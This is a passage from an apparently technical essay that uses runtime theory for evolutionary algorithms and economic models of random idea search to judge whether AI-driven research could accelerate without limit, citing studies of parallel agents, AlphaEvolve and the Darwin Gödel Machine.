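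The chance of improvement, (1 − p)ⁱ·p, is highest at p = 1/(i + 1). *Theory of Parameter Control for Discrete Black-Box Optimization* (2018) reports that this is the best possible adaptive rule for the (1+1) EA. Each wait is then close to e·(i + 1) evaluations, and half their sum is about (e/4)·n², or 0.68·n². The rule saves time mainly at the start, when the search can flip many bits with little risk to the few leading ones. Near the end, where the waits are longest, the rule saves almost no time because the best rate is almost exactly the standard 1/n.

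| Method on LeadingOnes | Main term | For 100 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rate, 1/n | 0.86·n² | 8,570 |
| Best fixed rate, 1.59/n | 0.77·n² | 7,720 |
| Best adaptive rate | 0.68·n² | 6,800 |
| Standard rate, with one flip whenever mutation would change nothing | 0.52·n² | 5,160 |
| One random flip per step | 0.50·n² | 5,000 |
| Best unary unbiased algorithm | 0.39·n² | 3,880 |
| Any algorithm that knows the order of the bits | 0.50·n | 50 |

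The two single-flip results come from *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018). Skipping the evaluations in which no bit flips saves more than any choice of mutation rate. The figure for the best unary unbiased algorithm is a numerical estimate in *On the Effectiveness of Simple Success-Based Parameter Selection Mechanisms* (2018). It limits the gain from tuning to a factor of 2.2 over the standard (1+1) EA, however large n becomes.

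Knowing the order of the bits makes the search about 170 times as fast at 100 bits and 1,700 times as fast at 1,000. The algorithm can then flip only the first wrong bit at each step, and about half of the bits are already right by chance when it reaches them.

An algorithm can also discover the order as it goes. With two strings to compare, it can find the next important position by binary search, changing half of the candidate positions at once and checking the effect on the score. This takes about seven tests per position for 100 bits and reduces the total time to O(n log n). The best unrestricted algorithm needs on the order of n log log n evaluations.

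Tuning the (1+1) EA brings only small gains, but a different algorithm in the same class can have a runtime that grows much more slowly with n. Doerr describes a version of Jump in which every string in the gap scores 0. For gaps somewhat shorter than √n, some unary unbiased algorithm needs only order n log n evaluations, as on OneMax. It can enter the gap and work out how many ones a string there has by testing a few related strings. The (1+1) EA rejects every string in the gap, so it needs about 2.65 million evaluations to cross a gap of three at 100 bits.

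### AI models as algorithm designers

Theorists found all of these methods by hand. In *Agentic Algorithm Design*, published in October 2026, Per Kristian Lehre had language models invent search algorithms and prove how fast they are. The first algorithm was random guessing, and a model had to prove in Lean that each new algorithm had a better runtime bound than the previous one. The system never ran the algorithms to compare them.

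The work passes through 28 stages. First the model describes a design in words and writes it as a formal definition. It then proves some basic properties, for example that the algorithm can reach every string, that it responds to scores, and that it is not random guessing in disguise. Next it invents a measure of distance from the goal, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Finally, it proves three facts about every step before the goal:

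- With probability at least p, the distance falls by at least ε.
- With probability at most p/2, the distance rises.
- With probability at most ε·p/4, the distance rises by more than ε.

The average progress per step is then at least ε·p − ε·p/2 − ε·p/4, which is ε·p/4. The starting distance is at most 1, so the additive drift theorem bounds the runtime by 4/(ε·p).

Lehre ran the full process 15 times with Anthropic's frontier models, across eight classes of problem, and 12 runs produced a complete proof. Nine of the 12 gave a polynomial bound without relying on unlimited computation between evaluations. Two relied on such computation, and one improved on random guessing only by a constant factor.

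On the standard test problems, the models rediscovered familiar methods. For LeadingOnes, one model used a mutation rate of 1/(i + 2), almost the optimal 1/(i + 1). The proven bounds were often loose. For OneMax, the bound was 2(n + 1)³, or about two million evaluations at 100 bits, but the algorithm needs roughly a thousand. The models' training data probably included these problems, so Lehre also invented a new problem.

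The new problem, CycleUncover, arranges an even number of points in a hidden circle. The task is to select as many points as possible without selecting two neighbors, so the best solution selects every second point. With 100 points, a selection without neighbors scores 100 plus the number of points selected, and any other selection scores only the number selected. A random starting selection almost certainly contains neighbors, so the (1+1) EA raises its score by adding more points. Once it has selected nearly all of them, it can reach a valid selection only by dropping about half of the points in one step. Lehre proved that the algorithm's expected runtime on this problem is exponential.

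Claude Fable 5.1 designed an algorithm that needs only order n² evaluations:

1. Select just two points. With 100 points, the score is 2 if they are neighbors and 102 if they are not.
2. Starting from one point, try random partners until one proves to be a neighbor. This takes order n tests.
3. Give the neighbor the opposite color and continue from there, until every point on the circle has a color.
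4. Select all the points of one color.

The proven bound is about 124,000 evaluations for 100 points. The model found the improvement by using scores to learn the layout of the problem, whereas the (1+1) EA uses them only to compare two candidates. The final selection combines facts from many tests, so the algorithm is not in the unary unbiased class.

Lehre also ran the process repeatedly on one hard problem, giving each round the algorithm and proof from the last. The task was to minimize a submodular function, one in which adding an item to a set has less effect when the set is larger. The scores were whole numbers from 0 to B. The table gives the proven bounds for n = 100, as multiples of B².

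| Round | Proven bound | For n = 100, divided by B² | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12·n·B²·(2n + 4)(n + 1) | 24.7 million | |
| 2 | 16·n²·B²·(n + 2) | 16.3 million | 1.5 times |
| 3 | 32·n·B²·(n + 1) | 323,000 | 50 times |
| 4 | 8.53·B²·(n + 1)² | 87,000 | 3.7 times |
| 5 | 8.13·B²·(n + 1)² | 83,000 | 1.05 times |

Only the third of the five rounds changed how the bound grows with n, bringing it to the same order as the bound for the Fujishige–Wolfe algorithm, a practical human-designed method. The other four improved constant factors. All five used the same type of algorithm, so some of the gains may reflect better proofs more than faster searches.

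The same model designed the algorithm in every round, and a better algorithm for submodular functions did not help it design the next one. The experiment therefore tests repeated improvement of a product, without the feedback to the designer that Good's argument requires, so the sequence is not a small intelligence explosion that stopped. It is also a single sequence of five rounds.

The staged process mattered a lot. When Lehre asked Fable 5.1 to solve CycleUncover in one go, it returned random guessing with a proven bound of 2ⁿ/2. Two open-weight models working together failed to complete even OneMax in 14 attempts. The runs were too expensive to repeat often enough for statistics, so 12 out of 15 is not a reliable estimate of the success rate on new problems.

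### Hard problems become cheap when thinking is free

Two of the completed runs exploited a loophole in black-box complexity. Their task was minimum vertex cover, which means finding the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. For general networks, Fable 5.1 tested each pair of points to learn whether a link joined them, then worked out the best cover without further evaluations and submitted it. The proven bound was O(n³) because runtime theory counts only evaluations, and the difficult part of the work required none.

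Doerr gives an older example, finding the largest group of points in a network that are all linked to each other. With 100 points there are 4,950 pairs, so an algorithm can test every pair, compute the answer and submit it as evaluation number 4,951. This model counts only evaluations and ignores the time spent on computation, which might be longer than the age of the universe.

The loophole limits what any of these bounds can imply about AI. If experiments take months and reasoning takes minutes, the number of experiments is a fair measure of research time. As reasoning replaces experiments, that number falls, but the total computation may not. The lower bounds are still valid, because unlimited reasoning cannot supply information that only a test could reveal, but they can greatly understate the time a project needs.

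### The no-free-lunch theorem

No search method is better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. David Wolpert and William Macready published this result, the no-free-lunch theorem, in 1997. It assumes that every way of assigning scores to candidates is equally likely, and it compares methods that never test the same candidate twice.

A case with three strings, each scoring 0 or 1, shows why this is true. There are eight ways to assign the scores. Suppose a search tests the first string and gets 0. Four assignments remain possible. The second string scores 1 in two of them, and so does the third, so the result gives no reason to test one before the other. Likewise, on a larger problem, no sequence of results helps predict the remaining scores.

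The assumption is very strong, because almost all assignments of scores to strings are patternless. For 5-bit strings with scores from 0 to 5, there are about 8 × 10²⁴ assignments, and only 32 are versions of OneMax. A good method easily beats a bad one on those 32.

The conclusion also holds for some smaller sets, including the needle functions. Doerr gives their unrestricted black-box complexity as (2ⁿ + 1)/2, which is the average number of tries needed to find the optimum by testing strings in random order, so no change of method can improve on it. Anyone who uses the no-free-lunch theorem to argue against an intelligence explosion therefore needs a reason to think that AI research resembles an even draw from all possible problems.

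### A thousand agents or a million

AI systems could also speed up research by working in large numbers. Lehre and Sudholt (2019), in *Parallel Black-Box Complexity with Tail Bounds*, studied unary unbiased algorithms that test m strings at once. Each round of m parallel queries can use all results from earlier rounds, but none from its own. For any function with one optimum, and m up to e^(√n), they proved that the number of rounds is at least of order

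n/ln m + (n·log n)/m.

The second term shrinks in proportion to the number of agents, but the first hardly shrinks, because large gains from random mutation are exponentially rare. Once most bits are right, the chance that one mutation brings the search z bits closer to the optimum than ever before is at most 2^(−z/2). That chance is at most about one in a thousand for a gain of 20 bits and about one in a million for a gain of 40. The best of a million attempts is therefore likely to gain only about twice as much as the best of a thousand.

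The next table applies the formula to 10,000 bits, with natural logarithms and the unknown constant factors set to 1.

| Agents (m) | n/ln m | n·ln n/m | Total rounds | Total evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,343 | 9,210 | 13,553 | 136,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,448 | 92 | 1,540 | 1.5 million |
| 1,000,000 | 724 | 0.1 | 724 | 724 million |

Going from ten agents to a thousand makes the search almost nine times as fast. Going from a thousand to a million only about doubles the speed and raises the total number of evaluations 470-fold.

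The absolute numbers are much less certain than the pattern. Lehre and Sudholt proved that a search with m agents almost never finishes in fewer than n/(60·ln m) rounds, which is 12 rounds for a million agents, while their best algorithm for OneMax needs at most about 4,140 rounds. That algorithm flips more bits when there are more agents and the search is far from the goal. This saves a factor of order log log m over the standard mutation rate, so better tuning again brings only a modest gain.

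They also calculated a cut-off number of agents for each problem. Up to the cut-off, doubling the number of agents can roughly halve the number of rounds with little extra total work. Beyond it, the total work grows faster than the time saved. The cut-off is of order log n · log log n for OneMax and of order n for LeadingOnes. For 10,000 bits and a constant of 1, that is about 20 agents for OneMax and 10,000 for LeadingOnes. Parallel agents are therefore most useful when each improvement is hard to find. An improvement on LeadingOnes takes order n attempts, so thousands of agents can usefully search for the same one at once. On OneMax, improvements are easy to find at first, so most agents in a large group find gains that the search cannot combine.

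### Comparison with the duplication exponent

The duplication exponent λ in the growth equation describes the same kind of loss. Research speed grows as m^λ, so if λ is 0.5, a thousandfold increase in agents makes research about 32 times as fast, whether the number rises from one to a thousand or from a thousand to a million.

The parallel bound has no constant exponent. Well below the cut-off, an efficient algorithm behaves as if the exponent λ were close to 1. Far above it, speed grows at most like ln m, which corresponds to an exponent of 1/ln m. That exponent is about 0.14 at a thousand agents and 0.07 at a million, and it keeps falling as more are added. If AI research worked this way, an exponent measured on small teams would overestimate the gain from very large ones.

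We can derive the consequence for an explosion by replacing the power in the growth equation with ln m. If better software only allows more copies to run, so that m is proportional to A, then the rate of change of A is at most of order A^(1−β)·ln A. If improvements never get harder to find, β is 0 and the rate is A·ln A, which Ord uses as an example of super-exponential growth without a singularity. If β is even slightly above 0, the percentage growth rate eventually falls toward zero, so extra copies alone could not sustain an explosion. This calculation is not in Lehre and Sudholt's paper, and it would fail if AI systems also became faster or better at choosing experiments.

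The bound also depends on AI agents searching by random, unbiased mutation of single candidates. Lehre and Sudholt's class excludes agents that learn which parts of a system cause errors, because they don't choose positions at random, and agents that merge two colleagues' improvements, because they use more than one earlier candidate. Methods outside the class can be much faster on OneMax. Erdős and Rényi's random strings do not depend on each other's scores, so a group of agents can test them all at once. For 10,000 bits, about 1,500 agents could test one string each, pool their results, calculate the target and confirm it in a second round. A million mutation-only agents would need at least 12 rounds, and probably hundreds.

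No comparable limit has been proved for agents that combine ideas. Doerr calls proving lower bounds for algorithms that use two or more earlier strings one of the biggest challenges in the field. For two-string algorithms on OneMax, the best lower bound is the one of order n/log n that applies to every possible method, while the best known algorithm takes about 2n evaluations. To argue from the parallel bound that a million AI researchers would achieve little more than a thousand, a forecaster would have to show that the researchers used one another's results only to choose which candidate to mutate next and how much to change it.

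## Can models of random search explain why improvements get harder to find?

The growth equation takes the difficulty exponent β as given. Some economists and physicists instead derive it by modeling research as random search, in which researchers draw ideas at random and keep the best one so far. Evenson and Kislev's *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (1976) describes applied research as a search through a given distribution of possible results. Muth's *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (1986) uses random search among a fixed set of technical possibilities to explain why costs fall as a factory gains experience.

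Like the (1+1) EA, this search is elitist, but it draws each new idea independently of all earlier ones, including the current best.

### The wait for the next record

With independent draws, p_k is the share of all possible ideas that beat the current best, and the next improvement takes 1/p_k draws on average. In the simplest version of Muth's model, the cost of a new method is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the best method so far costs 0.2, a fifth of new methods would be cheaper, so the next improvement takes five draws on average. That improvement brings the cost down to 0.1 on average, and if the cost were exactly 0.1, the next improvement would take ten draws on average. After t draws, the expected cost of the best method found is 1/(1 + t).

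*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) shows that part of this pattern holds for any continuous distribution. After K ideas have been drawn at random, the chance that the next one sets a record is about 1/K, because each idea is equally likely to be the best. The expected number of records is therefore 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which is about 7.5 for the first thousand ideas and 14.4 for the first million.

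Suppose that every improvement halves the share of ideas that are better than the current best. After ten improvements, one idea in 1,024 is better, and after twenty, about one in a million. If researchers test ideas at a constant speed, each wait is twice as long as the last, so they must double their speed after every improvement to keep a steady pace. If each improvement makes them only 50% faster, each wait is a third longer than the one before, and the wait after twenty improvements is 315 times the first. If each improvement makes them three times as fast, each wait is a third shorter than the one before, and infinitely many improvements take only three times as long as the first.

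Real records are less regular, because a new record is equally likely to land anywhere among the ideas better than the last one. On average, half of those ideas are still better than the new record, but a lucky record leaves almost none and makes the next wait extremely long. Over many records, the typical wait grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) per record, so research would have to speed up by the same factor to keep records coming at a steady rate.

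### What a record is worth

How much a new record speeds up research depends on how much better it is than the last one, which depends on the upper tail of the distribution of ideas. In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), the economist Samuel Kortum used this fact to explain why U.S. patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment rose sixfold.

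In his model, researchers draw ideas from distributions that never change, and they can patent only records. A fixed number of researchers produces fewer and fewer patents, because the chance of a record falls as 1/K. If the number of researchers grows by a constant percentage each year, the flow of patents settles at a constant level. This holds for any distribution of ideas.

Steady productivity growth also requires each patent to bring the same percentage gain on average, however advanced the technology already is. *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994) proves that only the Pareto family of distributions has this property. In a Pareto distribution, the share of ideas with quality above x is proportional to x^(−β), where a larger β means fewer outstanding ideas.

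This β is the difficulty exponent of the growth equation when researchers don't duplicate effort. The best of K ideas has quality of order K^(1/β), so doubling the quality takes 2^β times as much cumulative research. With β = 2, a field that has employed the same number of researchers for 10 years needs another 30 years to double the quality of its best idea, and 120 more to double it again. If research effort grows exponentially, productivity grows at 1/β times the growth rate of research effort.

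Applying the halving example to a Pareto distribution gives a condition for an explosion, although Kortum does not draw this conclusion. Halving the share of better ideas means raising quality by a factor of 2^(1/β). If research speed is proportional to quality, it rises by the same factor, so it doubles when β is 1 and more than doubles when β is below 1. The waits get shorter only when β is below 1, which is the condition r > 1 again, derived here from the distribution of ideas.

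Kortum's model fits the trends better than the levels. From 1957 to 1989, the number of industrial research scientists and engineers in the United States grew by 3.6% a year. Productivity grew by 2.0% a year in manufacturing and 1.3% in private business overall, which implies a β of about 1.8 or 2.8, respectively. But at β = 2.8, the model predicts that the share of the country's labor going into research would be at least four times the actual 3.3%, and a lower β makes the error larger. The model can match the 3.3% only if β is about 10 or more, and research would then explain only a small part of productivity growth, possibly as little as 0.2 percentage points a year. The model also predicts that better inventions make 3.6% of patents obsolete each year, whereas European owners let more than 10% of older patents lapse. Kortum suspects that imitation, which the model omits, explains the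 difference.

### Thin tails and recipes

Jones doubts that ideas must follow a Pareto distribution. For other distributions, the difficulty exponent changes as quality rises. At any given quality, the exponent is the percentage by which the share of better ideas falls when quality rises by 1%. For standard forms of each distribution, the last column below compares the quality that one idea in a million exceeds with the quality that one in a thousand exceeds.

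| Distribution of ideas | Best of K ideas grows like | Difficulty exponent at quality A | Gain from a thousand to a million ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, β = 1 | K | always 1 | 1,000 times |
| Pareto, β = 2 | √K | always 2 | 32 times |
| Lognormal | e^√(2 ln K) | grows like ln A | 5.3 times |
| Exponential | ln K | grows like A | 2 times |
| Normal | √(ln K) | grows like A² | 1.5 times |
| Gompertz | ln ln K | grows like A·e^A | 1.3 times |

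In the last four rows, the exponent grows without limit. If AI research drew independent ideas from such a distribution, r would eventually fall below 1, and an explosion that depended only on testing more ideas would die out.

Jones answers that the number of ideas can grow much faster than the number of researchers, because new ideas are often combinations of old ones. If a recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2^N recipes, about a million for 20 ingredients and a trillion for 40. If the distribution of recipe quality has an exponential tail, the best recipe's quality grows like the logarithm of the number of recipes, so it is proportional to N. If N grows by a constant percentage each year, productivity does too, even without a Pareto tail. With a normal distribution, productivity grows at half that rate. With a lognormal, its growth rate rises without limit,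 and with a Gompertz distribution, productivity rises by only a constant amount each year.

The tail explains only part of the difficulty exponent in this model. The exponent also depends on an assumption about how fast researchers add ingredients. Jones assumes a rate proportional to R^λ·N^φ, where R is the number of researchers, λ is the duplication exponent and φ is a number below 1. This has the same form as the growth equation, and substituting it into that equation gives a difficulty exponent of 1 − φ for an exponential tail and 2(1 − φ) for a normal one. If there is no duplication and each researcher adds ingredients at a constant rate (φ = 0), r is exactly 1 for the exponential tail and 0.5 for the normal one.

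The model also requires an enormous number of evaluations. Moving from 40 ingredients to 41 adds 1.1 trillion recipes, which yield only about 0.7 new records on average. Jones replies that researchers may be able to reject most bad recipes at a glance. He cites economist George Akerlof's remark that most combinations are like "chicken ice cream", and notes that chess grandmasters sort through huge numbers of possible lines very quickly. An AI system that could reject most proposals without running an experiment would have the same advantage. A runtime bound would then apply only to the proposals it tested.

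Patent counts can help decide between the two models. Kortum's model predicts a constant flow of records, each a sizable percentage gain, while Jones's predicts an exponentially growing flow of smaller gains. U.S. inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits Kortum's model, but they received 186,000 in 2019. A text-based measure of "breakthrough" patents rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century, though it was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980. Jones concludes that the data favor his combinatorial model, but acknowledges that legal changes may have altered what a patent represents.

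### Links between components

A technology usually has many parts, and changing one can upset others. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, extended Muth's search to such cases. Their model repeats three steps:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Draw new costs for it and for every component that depends on it, d components in all.
3. Keep the new costs if their sum is lower than before.

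The total cost never rises, so this is also an elitist search. Suppose new costs are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and every component currently costs 0.1. The chance that a change succeeds is 10% if the component stands alone, 2% if it is linked to one other and 0.11% if it is linked to three others. Once all the costs have halved, the chance is half as high for a single component and 16 times lower for a group of four.

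In general, total cost eventually falls as t^(−1/(γd)) after t attempts, where γ measures how rare cheap versions of a component are (γ = 1 for uniform costs). The number of components affects how soon this pattern appears but not the exponent. If quality is the inverse of cost, the difficulty exponent β is γd. Halving the cost then requires doubling the cumulative number of attempts when γd is 1, and multiplying it by eight when γd is 3. With a single component, the model is Kortum's Pareto case with β = γ.

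In real designs, some components have more links than others. A component can improve when the search picks it or another component that affects it. Each pick changes a group of components together, and a component's long-run progress depends on the size of the smallest group that includes it. The component whose smallest group is largest improves most slowly and eventually accounts for most of the cost. McNerney and colleagues call the size of that group the design complexity, and it replaces d in the formula. In one simulation with seven components, the slowest could change only as part of a group of four, while the next slowest could change in a group of two. Costs stayed flat for long periods, then dropped sharply when the slowest component improved. Progress was much smoother with four equally slow components.

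McNerney and colleagues do not discuss an explosion, but their results imply a condition for one. If AI research speed were proportional to quality in this sense, r would be 1/(γ·d). When costs are drawn from a uniform distribution, r is 1 for a technology whose components are all independent and 0.5 for one whose slowest component can change only in a group of two. An explosion would require low costs to be more common than under a uniform distribution, or a redesign that removed links as the search went on.

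The predicted power law resembles many historical cost records. In these records, unit cost typically falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, which the model reproduces when γ·d is about 3. This match is weak evidence for the mechanism, because γ is hard to measure separately and cumulative production is only a stand-in for the number of attempts. Some researchers also find that an exponential trend over time fits the costs of several technologies.

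A more direct test would count the links between components in real designs. Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, found too few published design maps to do this, so they used patents. For 27 technologies that improved by 3% to 65% a year, they counted how often the patents used six words, such as "prevent" and "overcome", that often signal a conflict between components. Technologies whose patents used these words less often improved faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, which accounts for about 31% of the variation in improvement rates. The result supports the direction of the prediction, but the words are a crude measure of links and the data do not test the exponent.

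### When researchers choose what to try

McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better than random trials. Even the (1+1) EA does better, though it knows nothing about the problem, because it builds on its best string. On OneMax with 100 bits, a search that has reached 90 ones has about a 4% chance of improving at the next evaluation, while a new random string has about a one in 600 quadrillion chance of having more than 90 ones. The scores of random strings are close to normally distributed, with a thin tail, but we can infer little from this about how hard it is to improve a string that is already good. Jones leaves for later work the case in which the quality of related ideas is correlated.

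Researchers can also learn where to look. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticizes earlier search models, including those by Muth and by McNerney and colleagues, for leaving out the exchange between science and technology. Evenson and Kislev's 1976 model had included one form of this exchange, in which basic research shifts the distribution that applied researchers search. If effort in both basic and applied research is constant, technology advances at the pace of basic knowledge, and the amount of applied research determines how far technology lags behind. Predicting an explosion or a stall from this model would require knowing whether basic research itself gets harder.

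A formula in Zabinsky and Linz (2023), *Hesitant adaptive search with estimation and quantile adaptive search for global optimization*, makes it possible to calculate the value of better choices. Let p be the share of ideas good enough to meet a target, and let b(u) be the chance that the next proposal is an improvement when a share u of all ideas would be. If a successful proposal is equally likely to be any of the better ideas, then

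expected evaluations = 1 + ∫ du/(b(u)·u), from u = p to 1.

The table applies the formula to two targets.

| Chance that a proposal is an improvement | Target: one idea in a million | Target: one idea in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| u (blind sampling) | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| √u | 1,999 | 2 million |
| Always 10% | 139 | 277 |
| Always 100% | 15 | 29 |

The last row agrees with the limit of 1 + ln(1/p) steps that Zabinsky, Wood and colleagues (1995) proved in *Pure adaptive search for finite global optimization*. Pure adaptive search visits only the points where blind sampling would set a new record and skips the failures in between. No one knows how to run it efficiently on problems in general, because it would have to sample only ideas better than its current one without first finding out which those are.

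For a Pareto distribution, the search process in the second row has half the difficulty exponent of blind sampling. Halving the exponent would lower β from 1.8 to 0.9 and raise r from 0.56 to 1.1, enough to cross the threshold. In the third row, the number of evaluations grows only with the logarithm of quality, so the difficulty exponent is effectively zero. A searcher whose success rate never fell would make exponential progress even if it tested ideas at a constant rate.

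Measured exponents already reflect any skill human researchers have at choosing experiments. *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Those researchers used theory and experience to choose their experiments, so their success rate evidently did not stay constant. The same figure could result from skilled search where very good ideas are rarer (a thin tail) or from nearly blind search where they are more common (a thick tail).

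AI systems would lower β only if their success rate fell more slowly than that of human researchers as improvements became rarer. A system that was twice as likely to succeed at every level would halve the wait for each improvement but leave β, and therefore r, unchanged.

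## Do AI-driven program searches meet the assumptions of the theorems?

Several recent systems propose and test programs automatically. A language model writes each proposal, a computer runs it, and the score helps decide whether later proposals build on it. The chance of success depends on what the model knows, as it does for a human researcher. Some of these systems have also improved parts of themselves, which makes them the closest existing test of the analogy between runtime theory and AI research.

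### Loops that rewrite programs

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, used a language model to rewrite single functions and produced new results in combinatorics. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, works on whole programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describe its loop:

1. A user supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate.
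2. The system puts some of the better programs found so far into a prompt.
3. A language model changes the code to produce new candidates.
4. The evaluator scores them, and the best correct ones join a database for later prompts.

The database can preserve variety with islands, which are separate subpopulations, or with MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each type, such as the best in each range of program length. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) is designed to need fewer tests. It rejects proposals that are too similar to earlier ones and learns which language models to use. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch is closer to the (1+1) EA. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs a short training experiment, and keeps the edit only if the result improves.

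Many such systems fix their search settings before a run, but *AdaEvolve* (2026) adjusts them to recent progress. It explores more on an island where improvements have stopped and gives more of the budget to islands with recent gains. If every island stalls, it prompts a language model for a different kind of algorithm. Exploration changes little unless gains are very large. Under the published formula, the chance of exploring falls from 70% to only about 65% when every recent step has raised the island's best score by 10%.

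*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the loop to the program that does the searching. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead. Each agent is a language model together with the code that gives it tools and organizes its work. At every step, an agent from the archive reads the logs of its own tests, chooses a feature to add, and edits its own code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if its score is lower.

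After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks tested from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best.

### Gains that reached the searcher

AlphaEvolve has sped up the training of Gemini, the family of models that runs it. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system sped up a key matrix calculation in Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. A scheduling rule that the system found also recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

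Even if Gemini training received its full share of the recovered computing, the two savings together would allow only about 1.7% more training. It would take between five and six such gains to match one 10% step in the growth model. With the same 1.7% speedup every round, the waits would shrink only if improvements became harder to find by less than 1.7% per round.

The savings in research time were much larger. Optimizing such calculations used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system took two days to find better rules for managing computer caches, which had previously taken people months. These savings are on single tasks, and the rest of the work of building a model may limit how much they shorten the generation time.

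The Darwin Gödel Machine provides more direct evidence of feedback. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the first agent made all the modifications. Its early gains soon tapered off, while the version with self-modifying agents kept improving. This suggests that the agents' changes raised the chance of finding further changes. However, the language model and the rules for choosing parents stayed fixed. The system changed only the code around the model, whereas Google DeepMind's savings changed the training of the model itself. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves.

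*What Improves, Who Drives It* cautions that a series of better agents does not show that the system has become better at producing them, since a fixed method could have produced them all. The value of a change can also depend on the model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the evolved code raised the SWE-bench score from 19% to 59.5%, but with OpenAI's o3-mini, it did so only from 23% to 33%.

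### Evolution and simpler searches at equal cost

A system that tests many programs may succeed more because of the number of attempts than because of evolution. *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares six searches on 40 problems from ALE-Bench, a benchmark built from programming contests. Every search used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and could use up to 600,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) per problem, which cost about four dollars.

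| Search | How it spends the budget | Programs tested | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent refinement | Starts afresh after every six versions | 54 | 1,560 |
| FlashEvolve | Short attempts, most starting from the best program | 41 | 1,542 |
| Sequential refinement | Revises one program throughout | 36 | 1,458 |
| AIDE | Expands the best program in a tree | 47 | 1,429 |
| Best-of-N | Writes every program from scratch | 96 | 1,426 |
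| ShinkaEvolve port | Evolves an archive of programs | 27 | 1,402 |

Best-of-N corresponds to the independent draws in the economists' models, and independent refinement resembles a short elitist search with restarts. Refinement scored 133 points higher than best-of-N with just over half as many tests, so building on earlier programs helped. The difference between independent refinement and FlashEvolve, Xu and colleagues' method, which also keeps an archive, was too small to separate from chance.

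The level sum shows how much an archive must help to justify the tokens it uses. If τ_k counts tokens per test instead of time, the expected number of tokens is at most the sum of all the τ_k/p_k. Other programs from the archive filled almost half of each ShinkaEvolve prompt, and ShinkaEvolve used about 26,000 tokens per tested program, compared with about 11,000 for independent refinement. The archive would therefore have to more than double the chance of improvement to justify the extra tokens. It seems to have lowered that chance instead. With twice the budget, the ShinkaEvolve port tested 47 programs, more than FlashEvolve's 39, and still scored 108 points lower.

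The comparison is limited because Xu and colleagues ran their own adaptation of ShinkaEvolve, which started from the problem statement, while ShinkaEvolve's published ALE-Bench results started from programs that another agent had already written. An archive might also be more useful with a larger budget. The choice of search mattered less with other language models. Five searches, not including ShinkaEvolve, scored within 175 points of each other with GPT-5.2 and within 42 with Gemini 3 Flash.

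Improving the search agent may matter more than choosing among these methods. Xu and colleagues cite AIDE², a project in which a stronger model rewrote a search agent over 85 rounds. The agent's score on ten ALE-Bench problems rose from 1,536 to 1,790 with the same five-dollar spending limit per problem. That limit does not cover the rewriting, which took about eight days.

### Selection from an archive

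An archive search can build on a weaker program, so the program it is working on may get worse. The level-sum proof still holds if the levels track the best score in the archive and the system never deletes its best program. Then p_k is the minimum chance that the next program tested beats every program found so far, whichever parent the system picks.

This chance includes the choice of parent. Suppose that only the best program can lead to an improvement, and that it does so in 10% of tries. A search that always chose that program would need 10 tests on average to find an improvement. If the search chose evenly among 40 stored programs, it would need 400.

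A growing archive can cause a much bigger delay. Zhang and colleagues point out that every agent in their archive keeps a nonzero chance of selection, so any path to improvement remains feasible with enough computing power. The level sum requires a stronger condition, that p_k has a fixed minimum. Suppose the archive starts with one agent, gains another at every step, and chooses evenly among them. If only the first can lead to an improvement, again in 10% of tries, the chance of success at step t is 0.1/t. Success is certain eventually, but there is a 47% chance of none in the first 1,000 steps and a 24% chance of none in the first million, and the average wait is infinite. The example shows that a nonzero chance of selection doesn't guarantee a finite average wait. It doesn't predict how long the actual system would take, because that system favors agents with high scores and few offspring,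 and several of its agents can lead to improvements.

The archive was useful in the SWE-bench run because it kept two ancestors of the final agent that scored below their own parents. A strictly elitist search would have rejected both. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version without an archive, which did worse. But that version always continued from the latest working agent, even if it was worse than the one before, so it was not elitist either. The experiment therefore does not show that an archive beats a search that keeps only its best agent.

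*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* reports a theorem about the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which measures an agent based on the performance of its descendants. Under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure, not just an estimate, would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine.

### Proposals that draw on knowledge and experience

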